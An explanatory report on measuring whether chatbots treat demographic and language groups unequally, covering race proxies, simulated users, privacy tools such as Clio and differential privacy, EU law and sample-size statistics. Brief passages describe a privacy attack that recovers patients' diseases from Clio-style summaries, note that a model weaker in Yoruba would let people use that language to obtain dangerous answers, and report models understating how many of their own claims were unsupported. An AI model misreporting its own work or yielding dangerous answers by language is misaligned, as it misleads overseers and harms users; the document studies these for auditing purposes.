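The shares must come from the provider's own users because they depend on the size of each group. Among Black and White voters in North Carolina whom the method assigned to one of those two groups, PPV is 0.77 and NPV is 0.89, so a measured gap would be 66% of its true size. If the method made errors at the same rates among users of whom only 5% are Black, PPV would fall to 0.34, NPV would rise to 0.98, and the measured gap would be 32% of its true size. By the same formula, the Yoruba detector above would cut any measured gap roughly in half.

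Mistakes in predicting people's groups can also mislead anyone choosing between models. Zhu and colleagues predicted race from surnames in a set of criminal records and compared several models trained on those records. For some models, the gap between races was 0.02 when measured with predicted race and over 0.10 when measured with actual race. Using predicted race also made one type of model look fairer than another when it was actually less fair.

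Zhu and colleagues propose a correction for cases where nobody has stated their race. It uses three proxies and estimates how often each is wrong from how often they agree. The method requires the proxies' errors to be unrelated, which would not be true of two proxies that both rely on surnames.

### When mistakes make a gap look bigger

If a proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, then by the formula it can only understate a gap, which makes it a cautious choice. Otherwise it could overstate the gap.

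Xin and colleagues demonstrated this with car insurance. They gave each North Carolina voter the average quote for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. Black voters' quotes were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when grouped by stated race. To isolate the shrinkage, the researchers replaced each quote with the average for the voter's stated race and then compared the assigned groups. The gap was $1.71, or 64% of the true gap, close to the 66% from the simple formula. But with the original quotes, the gap between the assigned groups was $3.42.

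So the proxy was expected to underestimate the gap but overestimated it by 29%. After adjustment for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by assigned race ($2.27) than by stated race ($1.74). However, the proxy slightly underestimated the raw gap between Hispanic and White voters.

The likely reason is that the postal area affects both the quote and the guess about race. This data set is close to a worst case, as the quotes depend only on area, age and sex. A chatbot's refusals probably depend much less on where a user lives.

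Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, use an invented lender to show how a proxy for group membership can exaggerate a gap between groups. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. If a proxy assigns everybody in the rich neighbourhood to A and everybody in the poor one to B, the measured gap is 100 points. In a second example, the lender slightly favours group B within each neighbourhood, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 46.

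One alternative is to count each person partly in both groups, so that someone with a 70% chance of being in group A adds 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. In the first example this gives exactly 40 points. In the second it gives 18, which is still too high. Weighting works only if people with the same surname and address get the same treatment whatever their race, which is a strong assumption in a test for unequal treatment.

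Chen and colleagues tried both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications with stated race, using only location as the proxy. Assigning each person to one group overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. The overstatement grew as the researchers required more certainty before assigning anyone. Raising the required certainty from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%, and those who remained lived in the most segregated areas. Running both methods is easy, and a large difference between their results is a warning, but the second example shows that the true gap can lie outside the range between their estimates.

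Proxies based on writing could easily have this problem with chatbots. Suppose half of a dialect's speakers write in heavy dialect and get wrong answers 20% of the time, while the other half write almost standard English and get wrong answers 10% of the time, like everyone else. The true gap is 5 points. If a classifier recognises only the heavy dialect, the measured gap is 10 points, because the classifier picks out only the speakers with the higher error rate. Dividing the measured gap by PPV + NPV − 1 would make the error worse.

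### Why the true gap often has only bounds

Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because neither the provider nor the census has records of both race and refusals. The provider's records contain surnames, addresses and refusals, while the census records contain surnames, addresses and race.

Suppose we know that 30 of the 100 users in an area belong to group A and the rest to group B, but not which users are in which group, and that the model refused 20 of the 100. If all 20 were in group A, the refusal rate was 67% for group A and zero for group B. If all 20 were in group B, it was zero for group A and 29% for group B. Both answers fit the records equally well, and adding more areas with the same group shares and refusal rate would not help us choose between them.

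Kallus and colleagues turn this into exact limits. Call all users with the same surname and area a cell. If $p$ is the share of a cell's users who belong to group A and $r$ is the share whom the model refused, then the share $q$ who are both satisfies

$$\max(0,\; p + r - 1) \;\le\; q \;\le\; \min(p,\; r)$$

Adding up the limits over all cells gives the highest and lowest possible refusal rate for each group, and these rates give the largest and smallest possible gap between groups.

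The limits are narrow only when the proxy is nearly certain or when almost everyone in a cell gets the same outcome. Suppose there are two cells of 100 users, with 95 people from group A in the first and 5 in the second, and everyone else is in group B. If the model refuses 20 users in the first cell and 2 in the second, group A's refusal rate must be between 15% and 22% and group B's between 0% and 7%. Even with a proxy that is right 95% of the time, we can therefore tell that group A is refused more often, but the gap could be anywhere from 8 to 22 points.

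Real proxies for race are usually weaker. Kallus and colleagues used county, income or both to compute limits on the racial gap in mortgage approvals, and all the limits were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. Adding income to county made almost no difference. They had more success with a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, because some genetic variants reveal a lot about both race and the right dose. The warfarin limits were narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the formula identified Asian patients less often than others. They were still too wide to show whether it identified White or Black patients more often, and chatbot companies have no user data as informative as a genetic test.

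The solution is to observe both group and outcome for at least some people. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues start from the census estimate and update it with a smaller set of people whose race and outcome are both recorded. They report more accurate estimates of the gaps in home loan and voter data. For a chatbot, a survey of a few thousand users would serve the same purpose, as long as those who answer resemble those who don't. Xin and colleagues mention that a trusted third party could instead hold the sensitive data and make the comparison for the company.

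### Letting a language model guess

Instead of using the census, a provider could have a language model guess which group users belong to from their chats. However, models in earlier studies were poor at identifying users from real chat histories, and GPT-5.2 recognised only a minority of Black users as Black from their names.

Models also make claims about users that go beyond what they were told. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three facts about each of 150 invented people, usually a job and a hobby or two. The models wrote texts such as a dating profile or a description of the person's home. Another model classified every claim about the person, and a human agreed with it on 95% of a sample. Depending on the model, 35–49% of the claims were based on a stereotype or had no basis.

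The tasks explain part of this, because describing a stranger's apartment requires making things up. In that task, 59% of the claims were unsupported, compared with 27% when the model chose a birthday gift. The study also doesn't measure how often the guesses were right, since a guess that happened to fit the invented person still counted as unsupported.

Models made more unsupported claims about people who fit a stereotype (44.8%), such as a female nurse who likes yoga, than about people who defy one (37.0%), such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights. This is the more worrying result for group comparisons because, if a model assumes that people who ask about nursing are women, a comparison of "women" and "men" becomes partly a comparison of nursing questions with other questions. The mistakes are then related to the outcome, so the measured gap could be too large or too small.

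Asking the models to check their own claims doesn't help much in choosing between them. Qwen3 8B rated 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge rated 48.7% of them as unsupported. Across the 12 models, those that rated the fewest of their own claims as unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims, although with so few models this could be chance.

Guesses about a user can also accumulate in a model's memory. In a pilot by Sun and colleagues, nine of the 12 models added guesses at a steady rate over eight rounds of conversation, and the fastest rarely removed any. The pilot used only two invented people and told the models to preserve what they had stored, so real products may behave better. Still, a checker who uses stored memories to sort users should accept only facts that the user stated, and should find the message where the user stated them.

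Predicting whether a user is a minor raises the same issues. A single accuracy figure can be very misleading. If 10% of users are minors and the system correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults, half of the users it labels as minors are adults, and PPV + NPV − 1 is only 0.49. If the product also applies stricter rules to everyone labelled a minor, the label itself causes refusals, so comparing labelled minors with labelled adults would mostly measure the effect of those rules. To find out how the product treats actual minors, the checker needs some users whose age is known from another source.

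### Recruiting people and simulating them

Recruited users can state their own attributes, and the checker can give them all the same tasks, so differences in topic can't explain a gap between groups. Users still word their requests in their own way, which most paired tests don't allow.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in four countries to use a customer-service agent run by GPT-4o, now an old model. Each person had four shopping tasks, such as returning an order. The American participants identified themselves as White speakers of standard American English or Black speakers of African American English. The researchers recruited about 40 people for each combination of age group and dialect or country, but could find only 22 speakers of African American English aged 55 or over.

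They also had language models play the customer, as many tests of agents do to save money. The last column of the table shows the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers, averaged over six levels of task difficulty.

| Participants | Agent succeeded | Error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
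| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |

The 11.2-point gap between the two American groups remained clear after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It is about twice the largest loss that Yang found by rewriting problems in African American English. But the agent may not have caused all of it. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the user, for example because the user misunderstood the task, and about a quarter to the agent. They didn't break down these failures by dialect, so the two groups may have differed in how they followed the instructions. Race and dialect were also correlated in this sample, and people who speak a dialect don't necessarily type in it.

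The differences between countries were not statistically significant, which is weak evidence that there are none. With about 160 conversations per country, a gap would have to be around 11 points to be reliably distinguishable from chance.

The simulated customers were a poor substitute for any of these groups, and worst for speakers of African American English. Some of the error would appear even if the researchers had rerun the simulation, because they sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated attempts each, but that can't easily explain why the error was so much larger for one group. Simulated customers were also too polite, using words like "please" in 39% of their messages compared with 20% for people. The agent's success rate across all 115 shopping tasks also depended on which model played the customer. It was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Seshadri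 and colleagues found that asking the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some groups, but a checker would need to compare the results with real people to know that it had.

Telling a model to play a member of a particular group introduces stereotypes as well. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 played 20 different characters from each of several races, genders and political leanings, and chose between two actions in everyday situations. Only 25% of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, while every character with other political views did. All the non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In nearly half of the 506 situations, all 20 characters from at least one group made the same choice, which 20 real people seldom do. When the researchers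 reran 306 of the situations on models from Google and Alibaba, the groups mostly ranked in the same order.

These 506 cases don't show how common such stereotypes are. The researchers rewrote situations up to three times until a difference appeared, and they didn't correct for the repeated attempts. They also tested how a model plays characters, not how an agent treats real users. Still, a company that tests its chatbot on simulated members of a group may be testing it on stereotyped versions of them.

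### What a crowd can judge

When a list contains hundreds of possible differences, someone has to decide which to investigate first. Alexander and colleagues put this question to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases. Different people who saw the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The combined votes still placed 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below, about four times as many as shuffled votes would produce.

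People prioritised situations with higher stakes and groups that all acted alike. They also accepted some stereotypes because they seemed true to life. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it fitted how women behave. Cases about gender ranked lowest overall, even though some had the largest possible differences.

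A crowd vote is a reasonable way to order a long list of differences if many people judge each case, but a low rank is no reason to dismiss a difference. Alexander and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from the groups that the cases portray and recording minority objections. If a difference affects non-binary users, a few dozen non-binary raters would probably notice more than 500 people from the general public would.

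## Measuring groups without exposing individuals

A provider needs to know which groups its users belong to in order to find unequal treatment, but every way of learning this creates a record that could harm the user if it leaked. This conflict is sharpest for small groups. Staff can easily overlook a small group because few of them speak its language and its bad results barely change the overall average. Its members are also the easiest to identify. Reporting that 3% of English-speaking users asked about HIV treatment exposes nobody, but if a company reports that one of 30 Yoruba speakers in a small town did, the neighbours may be able to guess who it was.

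### Practical protections and what they cost

The simplest protection is to delete names, addresses and phone numbers. This often isn't enough, because a few harmless facts, such as a language, a job and a town, can identify somebody when combined. Names are also a signal that a checker may want to study, so the provider has to record any group label it needs before deleting them.

Many organisations also set a minimum group size and publish nothing about smaller groups. But readers can sometimes work out a withheld number by elimination. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. A minimum also fails to protect people when everyone in a group does the same thing. If all 60 members of one congregation asked a chatbot about debt, publishing the total would reveal that each of them had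 asked, even though 60 may be above the minimum.

Minimum sizes can also hide the groups that most need checking. Suppose a chatbot has 600 Yoruba-speaking users, spread evenly over 30 topics, and each reported group must have at least 50 users. Each topic has 20 Yoruba speakers, so these users appear in none of the results. Merging the 30 topics into six would put 100 of them in each, but broader topics make an adjusted gap less reliable. Collecting data for longer also helps, unless the model changes in the meantime.

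Another protection is to limit who can read conversations, or to have a model read them instead of staff. This keeps strangers from reading users' chats, but native speakers need to read some of them to check the model's labels. Using conversations shared by volunteers can reduce this conflict, though volunteers may not resemble other users.

### Clio's four layers

Anthropic's Clio, which sorts conversations into clusters by topic, combines these protections. Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers:

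1. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Counting accounts matters because one busy user could fill a cluster.
3. Claude describes each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. Claude reads the descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

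"Private" here includes anything that identifies a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

To test the layers, the researchers had a model rate text from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which counts as private. After summarization, the figure was about 1.5%. None of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4.

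That is a large improvement, but the final zero is uncertain. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, there were only about 50 descriptions. Finding no problem in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The model that gave the ratings was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the private details in those examples were fictional ones the researchers had inserted.

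In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users in the published results of its pilot with outside researchers. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will protect users better but also remove more small groups from future studies.

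The protections depend on why Anthropic runs the tool. In research runs, staff have no access to raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Safety runs drop the minimum sizes and the final check of the descriptions, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. These weaker protections make sense for catching people who abuse the service, but they aren't needed to compare refusals between languages, so that comparison should use the research version.

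In 2024 Clio also offered no analysis by geography, as a safeguard against misuse. A checker with that version couldn't have compared people who write English in Nigeria with people who write it in the United States. (Anthropic has since adjusted at least one published result for country, so this limit may no longer apply to all its research.)

### Why layers are not a guarantee

Clio's protections rely on models following instructions, and a model can miss something. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats into 1,000 real ones from a public collection and simulated an outsider who knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom and could interfere with the data. When the copy ran on Claude models, the outsider identified the patient's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from the known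 facts alone.

Larger samples reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. With 100,000 chats and an outsider who knew five symptoms, only 2% of the patients remained exposed, but the outsider could be certain of the answer for those patients.

The summaries from the Claude version still mentioned the disease for 49% of the invented chats. This is consistent with Clio's own figure of 1.5%, because Clio's scale measures whether text identifies somebody, and "a man with lung cancer" does not. But that description may be enough to identify him to someone who already knows a few facts about him.

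Anthropic considers such interference possible but far too difficult for the reward. Annamalai and colleagues disagree, partly because outside researchers now know the details of some studies in advance. They didn't attack the live system, and they left Clio's final check out of their main runs, although a separate test showed that the check missed major leaks. One of them helped develop a rival method at Google. The risk to an average user is probably very small, but a provider that publishes health findings about a small group has good reason to want a protection that doesn't depend on what an outsider knows.

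### Differential privacy from first principles

Suppose a provider reports every week how many of its Yoruba-speaking users the model has refused so far. The total is 20 one week and 21 the next. Anyone who knows that only one person joined in between, and that nobody else used the chatbot, learns that the model refused that person. Deleting names wouldn't prevent this, and neither would a minimum group size, because the same inference works even if the group has 400 members.

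Differential privacy prevents it by adding random noise, so that the provider might publish 31 one week and 12 the next. The noise has to be large enough that the published number would be almost as likely without any one person's conversation. Formally, let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of data that differ by one conversation, and let $M$ be the procedure that produces the published result. Then for every set of possible results $E$,

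$$P(M(D)\in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in E) + \delta$$

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give a stronger guarantee. Many procedures also need δ (delta), a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than 1.105 times as likely with a person's conversation as without it. The guarantee holds whatever else an outsider knows, and no later analysis of the published result can weaken it.

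Adding or removing one conversation changes the number of refusals by at most 1. The usual choice for a count like this is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose probability density is highest at zero and falls by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ with each step of 1 away from it. Changing the true count by 1 therefore changes the probability of publishing any given number by at most that factor, as the definition requires.

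This noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. The table shows how uncertain it makes a refusal rate of 5% if each person has one conversation and the group's size is public.

| Group size | True refusals | Blur with ε = 0.1 | Blur with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 3.5 points | 0.35 points |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.35 points | 0.035 points |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 0.035 points | 0.0035 points |

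With ε = 0.1, a true rate of 5% in the group of 400 could easily come out as 2% or 8%, which is too inaccurate for most comparisons. In the group of 40,000, the noise would be negligible. Raising ε to 1 makes the small group measurable, but including one person's conversation can then make a given result up to 2.7 times as likely. No value of ε suits every purpose, because a refusal rate for recipes needs less protection than one for questions about abortion.

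Each new result about the same conversations weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. Ten results with ε = 0.1 each give a total of 1. A provider should therefore decide beforehand which few comparisons it needs. Splitting a count by language doesn't increase the total, as long as each conversation belongs to only one language.

Someone with 20 conversations could change the count by 20, so hiding that person's whole contribution takes 20 times as much noise as hiding a single conversation. Using one random conversation per person avoids this but discards some data.

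### Applying the guarantee to chat summaries

Noise is easy to add to a number but not to a sentence, and this is why Tamkin and colleagues did without differential privacy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, present a Google method that gets around the problem by turning text into counts and back. It works like this:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and another turns the summary into a list of numbers, much as in Clio.
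2. A clustering method with built-in noise finds the centres of the clusters, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The system counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise and skips clusters that then look too small.
4. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample from the cluster. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones.
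5. A model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step is never given a conversation, so it can't repeat a detail from one. The guarantee therefore holds even if a model doesn't follow its instructions. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the centres, the cluster sizes and the keywords. The list of keywords also has to be public or come from a procedure that adds its own noise.

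The cost is a severe loss of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared the topics it found with those from a simplified copy of Clio. With no noise, it covered 91% of them. With the weakest protection it covered 72%, and with the strongest only 8%, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting has a total ε of about 5 if we include the keyword list, which allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a conversation as without it. (This is a limit on the worst case, and the actual leak may be much smaller.)

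Small groups probably lose the most coverage under privacy protection. An early tightening of the protection removed 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that noisy clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Conversations on rare topics or in rare languages are the obvious candidates.

A model judge preferred Urania's descriptions to those of the simplified Clio in 62–70% of comparisons, but in separate ratings both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Urania also protects each conversation separately, and Liu and colleagues list protecting everything a user has written as an open problem.

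A checker who only wants to compare refusals between languages can use noisy counts for each language and doesn't need descriptions. Descriptions are more useful for finding out what kind of question the model handles badly, and a provider could use volunteers' conversations for that.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process certain sensitive data about people unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. *Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists these special categories: health, sex life and sexual orientation, race and ethnicity, politics, religion and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Language, age and schooling are not on the list, so a provider can compare Spanish and English speakers under the GDPR's ordinary rules.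 A guess about someone's race based on their surname probably is special category data, since the GDPR covers data that reveal ethnic origin.

This makes it hard to find discrimination. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) describes the problem as a clash between non-discrimination and data protection. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally offered an exception only to providers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants.

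The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and added Article 4a, which extends the exception to companies that provide or use "other AI systems and models". The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 4a doesn't name general-purpose models, but on a plain reading it includes them, and it doesn't limit the exception to the time before release. A chatbot company can therefore rely on it to check a model already in use.

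The exception is narrow. The data must be strictly necessary for detecting or correcting a bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Wrong medical advice for one ethnic group would probably qualify, while a slightly cooler tone might not. The company must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
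- Technical limits prevent re-use, and security is state of the art, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Because of these conditions, a company should normally start with a paired test using invented users, which needs no sensitive data about real people, and record what the test couldn't show. The ban on sharing seems to rule out Xin and colleagues' suggestion of giving the data to a trusted third party, at least under this exception, though outside auditors could still receive totals. Because of the deletion rule, a company that has fixed a gap may have to collect the data again to check whether the next model has the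 same gap.

Article 4a permits these checks but doesn't require them. According to National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 allowing such processing only when strictly necessary and within clear limits. The final text broadly follows that advice.

Published results fall outside the GDPR if they are anonymous. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) offer three tests for this: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other information or infer something about that person. The guidelines were open for comment until 30 October (Inside Privacy, 2026). Anthropic already checks its published clusters against these tests. Even if the results pass, the GDPR still applies to the provider's processing of personal data to produce them.

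The European Commission has proposed a separate GDPR exception for sensitive data in AI systems when removing the data isn't feasible, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on the wider package. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. Under that position, sorting users by race would still fall under the GDPR.

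### A contrast with the United States

US federal law has no general counterpart to the GDPR's rule on sensitive data, and what a company may ask depends on its industry. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants their race and report the answers, so researchers can compare approvals by stated race. For most other consumer loans, lenders generally may not ask, so regulators in the Ally Bank case had to estimate borrowers' race.

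No such federal rule covers chatbots, although some states have their own laws on sensitive data. An American chatbot company therefore has more freedom than a European one to ask its users about race. It also has fewer federal duties to limit access to the answers or delete them, so users must rely more on the company's own promises.

### Whether to guess what users haven't said

Guessing a sensitive attribute can harm people even if the purpose is fairness. A company might later use the guesses for advertising, hackers might steal them, or a government might demand them. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a list of users who are probably gay is dangerous to everyone on it, including people the company has misclassified. Some users have also chosen to keep the attribute private.

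But if nobody measures the gap between groups, the harm continues unseen. Users can't see the answers other people get, so a Spanish speaker who never learns about a voting deadline has no reason to complain. A company that refuses to collect group data can also truthfully say it knows of no discrimination, even if its model treats some groups worse.

A provider can usually learn a lot before guessing anyone's attributes. It can start with language, which isn't a special category of personal data, then run paired tests and recruit volunteers who state their attributes. If it still needs estimates for real users, it can add each person's probabilities to the group totals and immediately discard the probabilities, without storing a label for anyone. This seems reasonable for race if a paired test has already suggested that the model gives some groups dangerous advice. Going beyond volunteers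 is hard to justify for sexual orientation or immigration status, where a leak could ruin someone's life.

### Harm to a whole group

Aggregate statistics can reveal something sensitive about a community even when every member's privacy is fully protected. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, known as group privacy. Suppose a provider reports that speakers of a minority language ask about benefit fraud three times as often as other users. Employers or the police might then treat all speakers of that language with suspicion, including those who have never used a chatbot.

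Differential privacy can't protect a group from findings about the group as a whole, because it hides each person's effect on the results but preserves patterns across the group. These patterns are clearer in larger groups, so minimum group sizes don't help either. Anthropic's list of privacy harms covers small, identifiable groups but leaves out findings about large ones, because patterns in large groups are what the research is meant to find. Anthropic leaves concerns about group privacy to the design and approval of each study.

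Readers may also blame a community for an error in the measurement. If a filter wrongly flags Portuguese job applications more often than English ones, a chart of "harmful conversations by language" will make Portuguese speakers look like offenders. Publishing how often the model or the filter failed is safer than publishing how often a group asked for something. Asking members of the group to read a draft would help catch misleading wording.

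Publishing some findings about the model is also risky. If the model answers dangerous requests far more often in Yoruba than in English, anyone who learns this before it is fixed will know which language to use to get those answers. The provider can reasonably delay publication while it works on a fix, but it needs to set a deadline, since Yoruba speakers have an interest in knowing that the model is less safe in their language.

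## Sample sizes and false alarms

A provider needs to rule out chance before it publishes a gap between groups or spends money on fixing it. If a chatbot refuses 2% of harmless requests in English and 3% in Yoruba, a sample of 500 conversations in each language would contain 10 refusals in English and 15 in Yoruba on average, but could easily contain 13 and 12.

How many conversations the checker needs depends on two risks. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a gap that exists. If the true failure rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of conversations per group is about

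$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 2% and 3%, this gives about 3,800. The number is large because failures are rare, and even 3,800 conversations contain only about 76 refusals in English and 114 in Yoruba.

Halving the gap between two groups' rates, to 2% against 2.5%, raises the required sample size to about 13,800 per group. A poor proxy for group membership also raises it by shrinking the measured gap, and noise added for privacy raises it further.

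A sample that is too small also exaggerates the gaps it detects. With 500 conversations per language, the power is only 17%, and the measured gap must reach about 1.9 percentage points to count as significant. Any measured gap that is significant will therefore be nearly twice the true one, or larger.

### Several conversations from one user

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, but one person's conversations resemble each other. A nurse who asks about medication every day will meet many refusals, while someone who asks only for recipes will meet hardly any. If each user supplies $m$ conversations and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the checker has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

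$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2 between conversations from the same user, the required sample is 2.8 times what it would be if all conversations were independent, so each group needs about 10,700 conversations from 1,070 users. Collecting more conversations from the same users adds little information. At this correlation, ten conversations from one user provide as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as 4.8, with an upper limit of five however many are collected.

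Even a tiny correlation within clusters can greatly increase the sample size needed when the clusters are large. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in a large cluster randomized vaccine trial in schools* gives an example in which the correlation between pupils at the same school is 0.008. With 50 pupils per school, this raises the number needed per group from 4,644 to 6,465.

Test questions form clusters too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) for a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On a maths test that repeats the same 250 questions in several languages, accounting for the repeated questions nearly doubled it.

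Using the same questions in two languages makes a gap between them easier to detect, because a hard question lowers both scores and its difficulty cancels out. Paired tests have the same advantage. If the two outcomes for each request have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,950 requests, each sent twice, are enough to tell a rate of 2% from 3%. Free software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can do these calculations.

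### Five hundred tests at once

Suppose the checker compares 50 languages with the chatbot's average on ten behaviours. Even if there are no gaps, these 500 tests will produce about 25 false alarms at the 5% level. Testing every pair of languages would take 12,250 tests and produce over 600 false alarms. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, therefore tests each group only against people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. Each language would be compared with everyone who writes in another one.

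The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 500 tests, each has to reach a level of 0.01%, and the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5%. But the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.89, and the number of independent conversations needed rises to about 10,900 per group. Few languages other than the largest will have that many, so the correction reduces false alarms but makes real gaps in smaller languages easier to miss.

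A milder choice is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of reported gaps that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts from each test's p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if none existed. It has three steps:

1. Sort the 500 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit equal to its rank times 0.05/500. The smallest has to be below 0.0001, the second below 0.0002 and the twentieth below 0.002.
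3. Find the last p-value in the list that meets its limit, and report that gap and all those before it.

On average, at most 5% of the reported gaps will then be false. The limits become easier to meet as more gaps pass, so the method works best when there are many real gaps to find. The table shows how many conversations per group it takes to tell a rate of 2% from a rate of 3%.

| Rule | Independent conversations | Ten per user, correlation 0.2 |
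|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 3,800 | 10,700 |
| False discovery rate, if about 20 gaps pass | 7,500 | 21,100 |
| Bonferroni for 500 tests | 10,900 | 30,500 |

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves the guarantee only for groups that don't overlap. Languages can meet this condition, but ten behaviours scored in the same Yoruba conversations don't give independent tests. If all the languages are compared with the same English sample, an unrepresentative sample can also make dozens of them look bad at once. The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests are related, so it is safer for a short list of gaps that the provider intends to publish.

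### Harms too rare to count

Suppose the checker looks for something worse than a refusal, such as advice to take a fatal dose, and finds none in 3,000 independent Yoruba conversations. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance doesn't drop below 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.1%, so the true rate could be that high. With a million Yoruba conversations a year, about 1,000 would contain such advice at that rate.

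The shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure. Drug regulators rely on it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it applies to subgroups as well. If 300 users each supplied ten conversations, with the same correlation of 0.2, the limit in the example would be about 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

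The rule puts an upper limit on the rate in one group but doesn't show which group has the higher rate. Exact methods can't show this either while no harmful answers have been seen. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower limit stays at zero until one appears. Distinguishing a rate of 0.05% in English from 0.1% in Yoruba takes about 47,000 independent conversations in each language.

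Sending the same risky requests many times is more practical than waiting for rare failures to appear in the logs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), repeated sampling produced a harmful answer to many more requests than a single try did. The paper's method estimates how often a request produces a harmful answer, using 5% of the samples that plain repetition needs.

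The judge's errors become a serious problem when harmful answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, 3,000 answers will contain about three harmful ones and produce about 30 false alarms. People then have to read every flagged answer to find the harmful ones.

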